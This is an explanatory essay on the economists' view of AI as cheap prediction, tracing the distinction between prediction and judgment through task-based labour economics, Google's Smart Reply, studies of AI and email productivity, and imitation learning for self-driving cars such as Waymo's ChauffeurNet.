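# AI as Cheap Prediction: The Prediction-Machine View in Economics and What It Means for Automation

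## What does it mean to say that AI makes prediction cheap?

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management, have developed the prediction-machine view of the economics of AI in articles and books since 2016. They treat modern AI as a fall in the cost of prediction and ask what normally follows when a widely used input gets cheaper. Their answer has become a standard one. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) calls it "near-consensus", though the paper argues that AI has since made judgment abundant too.

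In McKinsey's *The economics of artificial intelligence* (2018), an article adapted from an interview, Agrawal explains that economists ask of every technology what it reduces the cost of. For AI, their answer is prediction, a word they use more broadly than most people do.

### Prediction without a future

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, use "prediction" as statisticians do, defining it as "using existing data to fill in missing information". This is broader than the everyday sense of a claim about what will happen. The missing information may be about the future, as when a bank estimates whether a borrower will default, or it may be an existing fact that nobody has observed. In this sense, a doctor who diagnoses a disease from symptoms is predicting that the patient has it now, and a bank that flags a card payment is predicting whether the person who made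 it was the cardholder.

Prediction in this sense includes naming the object in a photograph, even though the object is already there and nothing about the future is being forecast. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017), in *What to Expect From Artificial Intelligence*, take the example of an apple in a basket of groceries. A programmer could try to describe apples to a computer by colour and shape, but other things are also red and round, and the description would have to grow longer to rule out each one. With machine learning, engineers instead give the computer many labelled pictures, and it learns which features go with which names, including colour, shape, texture and, most important, context. When it receives a new picture without a label, it fills in the missing information by predicting a likely name.

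People mislabel about 5% of the pictures in ImageNet, the contest that did much to start the current wave of AI. It had a thousand categories, some of them hard to tell apart. An extract published in Outlook Business from the economists' first book gives the example of Tibetan mastiffs and Bernese mountain dogs.

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) count sorting things into classes as prediction, since the class is new information. They exclude the AI of the 1960s and 1970s, in which experts wrote rules for a program to follow. Their broadest definition, taking known information to generate new information, is too wide to exclude it, since even a pocket calculator fits. The exclusion depends on the statistical part of their definition, that the machine learns from examples and gives an answer that is only probably right. They decline to say whether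 human intelligence is itself prediction. Their claim covers only the technologies now sold as AI, which makes it easier to defend.

"Cheap" means cheap for a given quality, so the cost of prediction falls if the same computing power produces a better answer. The extract in Outlook Business gives card fraud as an example. In the late 1990s the best methods caught about 80% of fraudulent transactions; by the time of the book, in 2018, they caught between 98% and 99.9%. Going from 98% to 99.9% reduces the number of missed frauds from twenty in a thousand to one.

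### What happened when arithmetic got cheap

Before semiconductors, a "computer" was a person who did arithmetic for a living. Semiconductors made arithmetic cheap, and economists who hold the prediction-machine view use the effects of that change as their model for AI.

At first, people did more of the arithmetic they were already doing. The early customers were governments and armies, which had census tables and ballistics to calculate. Later, companies ran more calculations for accounting and for forecasting demand. Similarly, the natural first uses for machine learning were problems that businesses had always recognised as prediction, such as how much stock to hold, who will repay a loan, and what a patient's care will cost an insurer.

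As arithmetic became cheap, people began using it for problems that had never looked arithmetical. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb have used photography as their example since *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016), the article that launched the view. Film records an image through a chemical reaction, while a digital camera records it as numbers and software computes the picture from them. Arithmetic had become cheap enough to use even for everyday photographs. The economists expected prediction to spread in the same way, and by 2016 they could already point to driving, which engineers had recast as predicting what a human driver would do.

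Cheap arithmetic also changed the value of other goods. Economists call two goods substitutes if a fall in the price of one reduces demand for the other, and complements if it increases that demand. In the economists' 2017 example, golf clubs and golf balls are complements because cheaper clubs mean more golfers, who buy more balls. When arithmetic became cheap, its complements, including the sensors and software inside digital cameras, gained value, while film chemicals, a substitute, lost value. Human prediction is the obvious substitute for machine prediction. The complements, on the economists' account, are data, human judgment and the ability to act.

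That last mapping is the hardest part of the analogy to defend, and readers noticed at once. One commenter on the copy of the 2016 article on Gans's blog wrote that cheap machine mathematics had helped statisticians and quants, who knew what to do with the results, but had done nothing for people who were good at extracting square roots. The commenter took this as an objection to the word "judgment", and it is a fair one. The history of arithmetic is good evidence that some human skills will become more valuable when prediction gets cheap, but it doesn't show which ones. To identify them, we need an account of what people use predictions for.

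### What a prediction is for

The 2016 article splits any human activity into data, prediction, judgment, action and outcome. In its example, a patient goes to the doctor in pain. X-rays and blood tests are the data. The diagnosis is the prediction, and it includes what would probably happen under treatment A and under treatment B. The doctor uses judgment to weigh those prospects for this patient, given the patient's age, family and feelings about side effects. Giving treatment A is the action, and a full recovery with minor side effects is the outcome. Agrawal adds in the McKinsey article that a well-run organisation records outcomes and feeds them back as data to improve the next prediction.

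Judgment here means working out how good or bad each outcome of an action would be, which economists call its payoff. Suppose a bank has to approve or refuse a card payment. The uncertain fact, or state, is whether the payment is fraudulent. If the bank knew the state, the choice would be trivial. Since it has only a probability, it also needs to know how much it loses by refusing an honest customer and how much by approving a fraudulent payment. A fraud detector doesn't supply those two numbers, however accurate it is. The economists later built a formal model on this point, in which judgment takes time and effort and only people can do it.

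The 2017 article uses "judgment" more broadly than the strict sense of calculating payoffs. It lists ethical judgment, emotional intelligence and artistic taste as kinds of judgment that employers may want more of, and gives nurses' emotional comfort and skilled greeters in shops as examples. Comforting a patient is valuable work, but it is hard to see it as calculating a payoff. The optimistic forecast that people will be in demand for their judgment relies on this broader meaning, which the formal theory does not cover.

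Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb say that a prediction has no value without a decision. For example, one of their start-ups built a very accurate forecast of demand for perishable food such as yogurt. Agrawal says in the McKinsey article that the forecast is worth zero until a grocer uses it to decide how much yogurt to buy.

Suppose a shop buys yogurt at $1 a tub, sells it at $3 and throws away what is left at the end of the day. It can sell 100 tubs on half of all days and only 40 on the other half. Ordering 40 tubs earns $80 every day. Ordering 100 earns $200 on a good day and $20 on a bad one, so without a forecast it is the better order, averaging $110. With a perfect forecast, the shop orders 100 before good days and 40 before bad ones and averages $140, so the forecast is worth $30 a day.

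If a contract commits the shop to 100 tubs a day, the forecast is just as accurate but worth nothing, because the order is the same either way. If instead the owner hates waste and counts each binned tub as a further dollar lost, ordering 100 averages only $80, no better than ordering 40, while ordering by the forecast still averages $140. The same forecast is now worth $60, and the only change is in the owner's judgment of how bad waste is.

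### Tasks, jobs and who gains

Labour economists similarly break jobs into tasks. A task is one unit of work, and a job is a bundle of tasks that one person does. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) uses the example of making a smartphone, which involves designing it, making the chip, battery and camera, assembling the parts, checking the quality, and marketing and shipping the result. Each task goes to whichever worker or machine can do it most cheaply. In this framework, automation means that a machine takes over a task that people used to do. This need not eliminate the job, since the worker may keep the other tasks.

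The same technology can substitute for one task and complement another. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* gives the example of the spreadsheet. Before the late 1970s, bookkeepers spent long hours recomputing tables whenever a figure changed. Spreadsheet software eliminated that task and made accountants and analysts far more productive, because they could now ask what would happen under a different assumption. Autor (2015) argues in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* that journalists and even experts tend to neglect this complementary effect.

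Whether a person gains or loses from cheap prediction depends on whether their main skill is prediction. Agrawal and colleagues compare two cases in their 2019 paper on the labour market. London taxi drivers spent two to four years memorising the city's addresses and the shortest routes between them, which is a prediction skill. They lost most of their advantage when route-finding apps gave that skill to anyone with a smartphone. A brain surgeon's main skill is something other than prediction, and it becomes more valuable with a probe that predicts, during the operation, whether a patch of tissue is cancerous. The economists call the net effect on total employment an empirical question, and note that the apps may have reduced the taxi drivers' incomes while letting more people drive for a living.

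However, Acemoglu and colleagues show that a tool which makes workers better at a task, as in the surgeon's case, need not raise their pay. A better drill makes a worker faster at drilling, but if the factory has no use for more holes, it needs fewer hours of drilling, and wages can fall. Pay rises more reliably when technology creates new tasks for people. The researchers compared 500 groups of workers in the United States between 1980 and 2016. They estimate that losing 10% of its tasks to automation cut a group's wages by 12% relative to others, and that 10% more new tasks raised them by 8.5%. Those years largely predate machine learning, so the figures are not a forecast for AI. They do mean that even if the value of judgment rises, people with judgment will not necessarily earn more, because that also requires customers to want many more decisions.

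### One article and two books

The 2016 article appeared in the *Harvard Business Review* on 17 November, and *Prediction Machines* followed in April 2018. All three economists disclose that they have a stake in the industry they describe. Agrawal founded the Creative Destruction Lab, a Toronto programme for science-based start-ups, and co-founded Sanctuary AI. Gans and Goldfarb hold posts at the lab and have stakes in start-ups.

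The lab also gave them an early view of slow progress. In *Power and prediction*, an interview from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, Goldfarb recalls that they had written the book expecting a revolution. They did see one at Google and Amazon, but at most other firms, by 2021, they saw modest improvements that had not increased profits. Their second book, *Power and Prediction*, came out in 2022, the same year as an updated edition of the first. Its preface, according to a review for the engineering institution IET, includes both the words "We were wrong" and the claim that the economic model "remains useful".

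They changed the timetable and the unit of analysis. Goldfarb compares AI with electricity. Early factory owners swapped a steam engine for an electric motor and left everything else alone, which saved a little money. The large gains came when they rebuilt factories around the flow of production, which took about 40 years, from the 1880s to the 1920s. The book calls the first kind of change a point solution and the second a system solution. It places AI in "the Between Times", after people have seen what it can do and before they have reorganised around it. This is plausible, but a technology that was simply less useful than people hoped would have looked much the same in 2021. Goldfarb acknowledges this possibility.

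The second book also gives more weight to power, because once a machine makes the predictions, someone else can make the decisions. In Flint, Michigan, where lead pipes had poisoned the water, two professors built a tool that predicted which houses had them, and crews who followed it found lead about 80% of the time. Residents of the streets the crews skipped complained, politicians overruled the tool, and the success rate fell to 20%. Residents sued, and a judge ordered the city to follow the predictions. In Goldfarb's reading, separating the prediction from the rest of the decision exposed what the politicians were doing with their part. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022), in *From prediction to transformation*, argue more generally that as predictions become very accurate, the right to decide moves to wherever judgment is still needed.

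The economists have since applied the label to chatbots and image generators too, in *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine* (2024), though whether it fits them is disputed. Their division of a decision into parts has spread further than the label. Earlier work on generative AI treated evaluation as the scarce complement once machines produce plausible text in bulk. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) builds on that work and uses the economists' division to examine what happens when evaluation becomes abundant as well.

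## How is a task turned into a prediction problem?

Ordinary software does only what a programmer has specified, so a person has to know the steps of a task before a computer can do it. Economists used this requirement to work out which jobs computers would change. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) called a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Examples include monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line and moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line. Most adults can easily drive through city traffic or read the handwriting on a cheque, but these tasks are not routine in this sense.

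People can drive without being able to state the rules they follow. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Engineers cannot program a process that nobody explicitly understands, and Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, calls this limit on automation Polanyi's paradox. His examples include breaking an egg over the edge of a bowl, recognising a bird from a glimpse and writing a persuasive paragraph.

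This distinction explained a lot about how work changed in the last decades of the twentieth century. Autor and colleagues combined descriptions of what American jobs involve with employment data from 1960 to 1998. They found that from the 1970s on, workers did less routine work and more work that involved analysis or dealing with people, and that most of the shift happened in industries that were computerising quickly. The shift was small in the 1960s, before computers had spread. The economists left open whether the limit would last. They wrote that nonroutine mental tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers, and mentioned neural networks in a footnote as a technology still under development.

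### Getting round the missing rules

Before machine learning, engineers could get round the problem by simplifying a machine's surroundings until a few rules were enough, which Autor calls "environmental control". Robots install windscreens in car factories, but human technicians replace broken ones, because a repair takes far more adapting on the spot. In the warehouses Autor describes, robots carry whole shelves across a flat floor, and people handle all the goods.

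Machine learning removes the need to state the rules. Autor's example is a chair, which is as hard to define as the apples in the economists' 2017 article. Some chairs have no back or no legs, and a definition loose enough to include them also includes tables. An algorithm can instead learn to recognize chairs from labelled pictures. Autor notes the irony that programmers can't learn from the trained program why it does what it does.

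Autor was unsure how far this approach would go. A program that compares shapes may miss that chairs are made for sitting. A traffic cone looks somewhat like a chair, but anyone who thinks about human anatomy can tell that it would make a bad seat. Some researchers also suspected that learning from examples would give the right answer on average but miss the most important exceptions. Image recognition has improved so much since 2014 that mistaking a traffic cone for a chair is no longer much of a worry, but missing important exceptions still is, above all in driving.

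### From a task to a target

Suppose a company wants software to help it recruit. Agrawal and colleagues describe recruiting as using résumés, cover letters, LinkedIn profiles and interview transcripts to predict which applicants will perform best. The missing information is how well each applicant would do the job. Most of the hard choices remain, and the company has to make several of them before anyone trains a model.

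To predict which applicants will do a job well, a company needs a target that it can measure. It has no direct record of this, but it may have supervisors' ratings, sales figures and a record of who stayed, which measure different things. A model that predicts who will stay for two years may favour people with few other options, while a model that predicts supervisors' ratings will reproduce any biases the supervisors had.

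The company then needs examples that pair past applicants with outcomes. It knows how the people it hired performed, but not how the people it rejected would have. If its recruiters never hired anyone without a degree, its records contain nothing about how such people perform, and collecting more of the same records won't help.

The model's output is a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the company acts. That depends on how much each kind of error costs. Suppose that interviewing an unsuitable applicant wastes $200 of staff time, and overlooking a suitable one costs $1,800. If *p* is the chance that an applicant is suitable, an interview is worthwhile when *p* × 1,800 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 200, or when *p* is above 10%. If the company is short of staff and overlooking a suitable applicant costs $3,800, the cut-off falls to 5%, and the company interviews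 more applicants even though the predictions are the same.

These costs are payoffs, so setting them is judgment in the economists' strict sense. Agrawal and colleagues similarly ask how likely disease must be before a doctor orders a biopsy. The answer depends partly on the patient's age and medical history, which a hospital can record, and partly on the doctor's sense of the patient's personality and preferences, which is much harder to write down.

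Finally, the company has to decide how to act on the prediction. The software could reject everyone below the cut-off, or it could give a recruiter a ranked list to use or ignore. To automate the decision completely, the company must specify in advance what to do for every possible prediction. This is easiest when there are only two options, such as accepting or refusing a credit application, and Agrawal and colleagues noted in 2019 that most decisions made by machines were of this kind.

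### Actions, states and text

The choice of target also determines whose judgment ends up in the system. A model can be trained to predict what a person would do, which engineers call imitation learning. A&K Robotics, a company that Agrawal and colleagues describe, adds sensors and a motor to human-operated cleaning machines, then trains a model on data from the operators. Engineers have used the same approach for cars. Nobody has to calculate payoffs, because the operators already weighed them, at least roughly, when they chose where to steer. But the model learns only the operators' choices, not their reasons or whether the choices were good. It also has little relevant data for situations that no operator faced.

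Another option is to predict the state of the world, such as whether a patient is having a heart attack. Emergency doctors have to decide which patients to test for one. Agrawal and colleagues report a 2018 study by Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who found that doctors tested many low-risk patients and failed to test many high-risk ones. A model trained to imitate these doctors would reproduce both mistakes, whereas a model that predicts heart attacks can reveal them. Even an accurate prediction leaves out the payoffs, so someone still has to decide how many unnecessary tests are worth doing to catch one more heart attack.

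A third kind of target is the next piece of text. Examples are plentiful because hiding a word in any document creates one, with the hidden word as the right answer. Language models are first trained on this target. This target doesn't account for whether a sentence is true or whether anyone ought to send it, since a sentence can be likely just because many people write it. With an email reply, predicting the next text also means predicting what a person would do.

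### How Smart Reply chose three answers

Google engineers studied several million pairs of emails and replies and found that about a quarter of the replies had 20 words or fewer, counting punctuation marks as words. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes the feature Google built to handle these short messages. It offered users of Inbox by Gmail, a Google email app, three brief replies that they could send with one tap. Google trained it on 238 million messages, 153 million of which had received no reply.

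The unanswered messages were useful because the system first had to predict whether an email would get a reply. A neural network estimated the chance that the user would answer from a phone, based on the words in the message and on signals such as whether the sender was in the user's address book. The user saw suggestions only if the estimate was high enough, which was the case for about 11% of messages. The engineers observed that it may be better to set the cut-off slightly too low, because an unused suggestion does very little harm. A recruiter's cut-off also depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

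For the messages that passed, a larger network scored possible replies. It read the email and then estimated the probability of each word of a reply, given the email and the words before it. The score of a whole reply is the product of these probabilities:

$$P(r_1,\dots,r_m \mid o) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(r_i \mid o, r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

Here *o* is the original email and *r*₁ to *r*ₘ are the words of the reply. If the network gives a 0.2 chance that the reply starts with "I'll", a 0.5 chance that "be" comes next, and a 0.6 chance that "there" follows, then "I'll be there" scores 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06.

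To test the network, the engineers checked where it ranked real replies among all the candidates. The real reply was in the top ten 48% of the time. For a system that ignored the email and always offered the most common replies, the figure was 32%. Reading the email therefore helped a lot, but much of the success came from people sending the same few replies over and over.

However, the likeliest reply was often a bad suggestion. People write "your the best!", "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone", and a network trained on real email learns these too. The engineers therefore made it choose from a fixed set of replies. To build the set, they took a few million of the most common sentences and labelled a few examples by hand for each of about 100 groups, based on meaning. Software then extended the groups and found new ones, and human raters checked the results. Restricting the replies is close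 to Autor's environmental control, since it makes the problem safer by limiting what the machine can do.

The three suggestions also had to be useful together. For the email "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", nine of the ten highest-scoring replies were acceptances, and the other was "What time?" The engineers penalised replies that would fit almost any email and allowed only one reply per meaning. If the top two included an acceptance and the top three included no refusal, they replaced the third with the highest-scoring refusal. The user then saw "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow".

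This last rule overrides the prediction even where it is accurate. Kannan and colleagues believed that refusals scored low because people accept more often, or decline less bluntly. They added refusals anyway because they thought users should have a real choice. This seems to have worked. The third position received 20% of the taps, and the click rate on suggestions fell by about 7.5% when the engineers removed all the variety rules. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes a later version that kept both the first filter and the variety rules.

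Smart Reply therefore supports the prediction-machine view with a qualification. Two of its four parts predict whether the user will reply and what the reply will be. The other two, the approved set and the variety rules, contain the engineers' views about what makes a good suggestion. In the economists' account, a person usually applies judgment when making a decision. Here Google's engineers applied some of it once, in advance, for everyone who used the app.

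### How many replies it wrote

Kannan and colleagues reported in 2016 that Google's Smart Reply helped write 10% of replies in Inbox on phones. By May 2017 the share was about 12%, still for Inbox on phones (Strope and Kurzweil, 2017, *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*). Google was then adding the feature to Gmail's phone apps, where users could send a suggestion immediately or edit it first (Bullock, 2017, *Save time with Smart Reply in Gmail*).

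The other figure is for Gmail as a whole. Agrawal and colleagues cite a press report that Smart Reply generated 10% of all Gmail replies in 2018, within weeks of Google making it the default for 1.4 billion accounts. Google vice president Prabhakar Raghavan similarly told a company conference that "over 10 percent" of Gmail replies were "machine written and human accepted". iTnews' *Google packs more AI into its G Suite* quotes him but also describes the figure as one in ten Gmail *users*, which is a different quantity. The 2018 figure is more impressive because it isn't limited to phones, where typing is a nuisance. Neither figure measures time saved, and Smart Reply replaced the shortest replies.

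### Email since 2018

In January 2026 Google renamed the feature Suggested Replies and began matching the user's own style. Blake Barnes, who runs Gmail, told Fortune (2026) that the system analyses the tone, greetings and sign-offs in a person's past emails. It now predicts what this user would write, rather than what Gmail users in general would write. Help Me Write drafts whole emails from a prompt. Google says that 70% of the business customers who use it in Gmail or Google Docs have taken its suggestions, but the figure doesn't measure how often they did so or how much they rewrote. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* also announced automatic summaries of long email threads.

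*Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) cites an experiment by Fu and colleagues, who found that whole-email suggestions turned people into editors and made them faster. With sentence-by-sentence suggestions, people kept a greater sense of agency and wrote more original text. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) describes email agents that go further, managing and answering mail on the user's instructions without the user having to tap for each reply.

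The best evidence on time saved comes from a randomised experiment that Microsoft ran with 66 large firms in 2023 and 2024. Half of the 7,137 workers received Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for Outlook, Word and Teams. The May 2025 version of the study, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), found that people who used Copilot in more than half the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, compared with an average of 11.7 hours before. The saving was 1.3 hours for everyone who received a licence, whether or not they used it. The more recent estimate is about two hours, which *Need or Reputation?* also cites.

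At least part of the time saved was reading time. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same experiment, found that users spent half an hour less each week reading email, because they opened fewer messages and spent less time on each. They replied to about as many conversations as before. Dillon and colleagues suggest that summaries and search explain the drop in reading time. If so, predicting what matters in an inbox may be as useful as predicting the reply.

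ActivTrak, which sells workplace-monitoring software, found the opposite. It compared 10,584 people in the 180 days before and after they started using AI, and the time they spent on email rose by 104%. But the study had no comparison group, and time rose in every category of work it measured, so the increase looks more like people taking up AI when they get busier than an effect of AI on email. The Microsoft experiment can't settle the question either, because the typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. When everyone can write emails with almost no effort, people may send more of them, and other people or machines will have to read them.

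Even when AI saves time, it may add little to output. The economist Anders Humlum told Fortune (2025) that AI saves much less time across a broad range of occupations than in those most earlier research chose to study. Workers in his study put more than 80% of the time they saved into other work, some of which existed only because of AI. Many people also don't use AI for email yet. In a June 2026 survey reported by TechInformed, 30% of US office workers used it to write emails and 22% to read them, though the survey came from Fyxer, which sells an AI email assistant.

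### The assistant and the loan clerk

Agrawal and colleagues used O*NET, a US database of the tasks in almost 1,000 occupations, to see who would lose work to a tool like Smart Reply. One of the tasks, "prepare responses to correspondence containing routine inquiries", appears in nine occupations: executive assistants, receptionists, bank tellers, legal secretaries, medical secretaries, and correspondence, licence, insurance policy and loan clerks.

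Executive assistants usually draft replies for someone else, who decides whether to send them. If software gives the drafts directly to that person, the assistant has nothing left to do on this task. A loan clerk answering an applicant's question both drafts the reply and decides what to send, so the clerk can let the software do the drafting and still make the decision. On this argument, the same prediction replaces labour in one job and enhances it in the other eight because of who has the authority to send the email, since the quality of the software and the difficulty of the writing are the same in both cases.

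Agrawal and colleagues had no data on what happened to these workers, so their argument rests on descriptions of tasks. The line between the occupations is also less sharp than they suggest. Many legal and medical secretaries presumably draft letters for a lawyer or doctor to approve, which would put them in the same position as the executive assistant. Enhancing clerks' work may not benefit the clerks. As with the better drill, faster replies mean fewer hours of work unless the number of enquiries grows.

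The clerk's position also depends on the tool only drafting replies, as Smart Reply always did. If the lender lets an agent answer routine enquiries by itself, the clerk no longer drafts those replies or decides what to send. Whether the lender should allow this depends on how often the agent would be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do, such as telling an applicant that the lender had approved a loan when it hadn't.

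## What happened when driving was treated as prediction?

Driving is a much harder test than email suggestions of the idea that a machine can do a task by predicting what a person would do, because a bad steering decision can kill someone. The economists were already using driving as an example in 2016. Ten years later, driverless taxis carry paying passengers in more than a dozen American cities, but getting there took much more than imitating human drivers.

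### Copying a good driver

Engineers automated vehicles long before machine learning, but only inside places like factories and warehouses. In the McKinsey article, Agrawal explains that they wrote an instruction for each situation, such as stopping if a person walks in front of the vehicle or going to the next shelf if one is empty. A city street has too many possible situations for this. It may be dark or raining, a child may run into the road, an oncoming car may be signalling, and several of these may happen at once.

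A driver can respond in only a few ways, by turning left or right, braking or accelerating. Agrawal proposes predicting what a good human driver would do instead of listing if-then rules. A person drives while cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, record the surroundings. The machine predicts the driver's next action, and its model is corrected whenever the prediction is wrong. Once the predictions are good enough, the machine can carry out the action itself.

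Agrawal and colleagues add an economic reason for removing the driver. Machines react faster than people, and a machine with radar can sometimes predict a crash before a person could. A warning half a second early is little use to a driver who needs longer to respond, so most of the benefit comes from letting the machine brake. When there is more time, the same technology can help the driver instead, as when a car beeps because something is probably in the blind spot.

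Labour economists had recently used driving as an example of work that computers could not do. *The New Division of Labor* (Levy and Murnane, 2004) set out which tasks would stay with people. In a remark quoted in *The Future of Employment*, Levy and Murnane wrote that a driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to take in so much at once that it is "hard to imagine" anyone working out the rules. Six years later, in October 2010, Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves.

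Levy and Murnane (2005), in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands*, recognized that machine learning lets computers do well at tasks whose rules can be estimated from past cases, such as predicting mortgage defaults from fourteen items on an application. They put the left turn in a harder category, alongside writing a legal brief, for two reasons. A truck driver uses sights, sounds and the feel of the brake pedal, which are hard to put into a form that a computer can process. Even with that information, they thought, nobody was likely to find the rules, whether by writing them down or by estimating them from data.

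They therefore misjudged how far learning from examples would reach, but they allowed for such a mistake, since the 2004 book says that the boundary between human and computer work shifts as computer science advances. They also picked a good example, because a left turn with no light or sign to hold back the traffic is one of the hardest manoeuvres for any driver, according to Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike*. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, trains its cars specifically for it.

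### Why small errors grow

Imitation learning usually treats each moment of a drive as a separate prediction of what a human driver did in those surroundings. Treating predictions separately works well for labelling photographs, because a wrong label on one doesn't affect the next. In driving, however, each action changes what the car faces next. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that this makes errors compound.

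Suppose the model steers slightly too far to the right, and the car ends up half a metre closer to the kerb than the human drivers ever went. Good drivers rarely get into trouble, so the training data contain few examples of how to recover. The model's next prediction is therefore more likely to be wrong, and it may take the car into a position even less like those in the training data.

Let ε be the chance that the model makes a mistake at any one step, measured in the situations that the human drivers met, and let *T* be the number of steps in the trip. If mistakes had no consequences for later steps, the expected number would be *T*ε. In the worst case, a single mistake takes the car so far from the data that every later step is wrong too. A first mistake at step *t* then spoils the remaining *T* − *t* steps, and adding this up over the trip gives roughly

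$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T-t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,T^2\epsilon$$

The formal result compares the total cost of a trip, written *J*, for the learned driver π and the human expert π\*, where each step costs between 0 and 1:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

A model that makes five decisions a second makes 100 in a 20-second drive. If it errs once in 10,000 decisions and its mistakes are independent, it will average 0.01 mistakes per drive, while the bound allows one. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the independent figure to 0.02 and quadruples the bound to four. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the bound can't be tightened in general, because on some problems the number of mistakes does grow with the square of the length. The bound is still a worst case, and a car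 that can easily get back into its lane will do much better.

Ross and colleagues also propose a remedy called DAgger. The learner drives, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner got into, and the engineers add those answers to the data and train again. After enough rounds, the data cover the learner's own mistakes. The extra loss then grows with *uT*ε, where *u* is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the total grows only in proportion to the length of the trip. They tested the method on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where crashes do no harm, but on a real road somebody has to sit in the car while the learner makes its mistakes.

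Later theory is more encouraging. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies learners that only watch recordings. It shows that, for a given number of recordings, the shortfall need grow only in proportion to length if training heavily penalises the model for giving a low probability to what the expert did. This requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a single model, used at every step, that is flexible enough to reproduce the expert exactly. Human drivers aren't that consistent, since one will take a gap in traffic that another lets go. When the expert's choices vary, the paper finds that growth with the square of length is unavoidable in general, although it can still be avoided where mistakes are easy to recover from.

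### What Waymo added to imitation

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes Waymo's attempt to teach a neural network to drive by imitation at scale. The researchers trained the network on 30 million examples of expert driving, equivalent to about 60 days of continuous driving. Its task was easier than the one in Agrawal's sketch because a separate perception system had already turned the sensor data into an overhead map showing lanes, traffic lights, the planned route and a box for each vehicle or pedestrian. The network predicted where an expert would take the car over the next two seconds, and other software turned that path into steering and braking.

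Even so, imitation alone was not enough. When a car was parked at the side of a narrow street, the network sometimes got stuck behind it or hit it, although there was room to pass.

One problem was that the network could predict well for the wrong reasons. Its inputs included the car's recent positions, and in recordings of people approaching a stop sign, the car is already slowing down. The easiest way to predict its next position is to extend that motion and ignore the sign. A network that learns this will stop at a stop sign only if it is already braking, so on the road, where it has to start braking on its own, it will never stop. The engineers hid the past motion in half of the training examples so that the network had to use its other inputs.

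The engineers also created examples of mistakes that expert drivers don't make. They took recorded drives, moved the car up to half a metre off its path and turned it by up to 60 degrees, then drew a smooth path back. Some of these drives went off the road or through other vehicles. The engineers kept them in and added penalties whenever the car's predicted position overlapped another object or ground that wasn't road. For a random half of the examples, they switched off the part of the training that rewarded matching the human.

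To find out which of these changes mattered, Bansal and colleagues tested several versions in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation. Every version could follow a lane and stop at signs and red lights. When a parked car blocked the way, the final version crashed in 10% of cases, some of which left too little time to steer round it, while the others crashed about half the time. When the car started off-centre on a bend, the final version always recovered, while the version trained only to imitate never did. The final version was not the best behind a slow car, where it sometimes tried to overtake too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road.

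Another test measured how closely each version predicted the path a human expert took in 10,000 recorded moments of driving. The pure imitator was more accurate than the final version, even though it drove far worse and crashed more. This is the most telling result for the prediction-machine view, because the model that better predicted a good human driver's choices was not the better driver.

The final version was still a prediction machine, as the economists can reply, in the sense that it predicted a path from data. But it drove well partly because it was trained with penalties for crashing and leaving the road, and setting such payoffs is judgment in the economists' sense. In Agrawal's sketch, the machine learns the driver's judgment simply by copying the driver's actions. Waymo's engineers had to add some of that judgment by hand, much as Google's engineers had to add refusals to Smart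 Reply.

The resulting system drove a real car through turns and stop signs, but Bansal and colleagues wrote that it was "not yet fully competitive" with motion planning, in which software searches for a good path instead of copying one. It could not handle U-turns, and its map extended only 64 metres ahead, which was too short for joining a fast road. They expected the biggest improvements to come from exploring rare and difficult situations in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to improve a score.

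### Driverless cars in late 2026

A driverless car has to predict what the objects around it are, where each will go next, and what will happen if it takes a given path. ChauffeurNet trained one network to predict other road users' movements, the drivable area and the car's own path. Planning means choosing among possible paths, and it can include limits that apply whatever the model predicts, such as the speed limit. Simulation lets engineers replay a recorded drive with the software driving, so its errors build up as they would on the road without anyone getting hurt.

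People also help Waymo's cars remotely. Between July and September 2026, the cars stopped for help from Waymo's remote team 161,824 times in California, according to state utilities regulator figures analysed in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is about 4 stops for every 100 rides, or one for every 200 miles.

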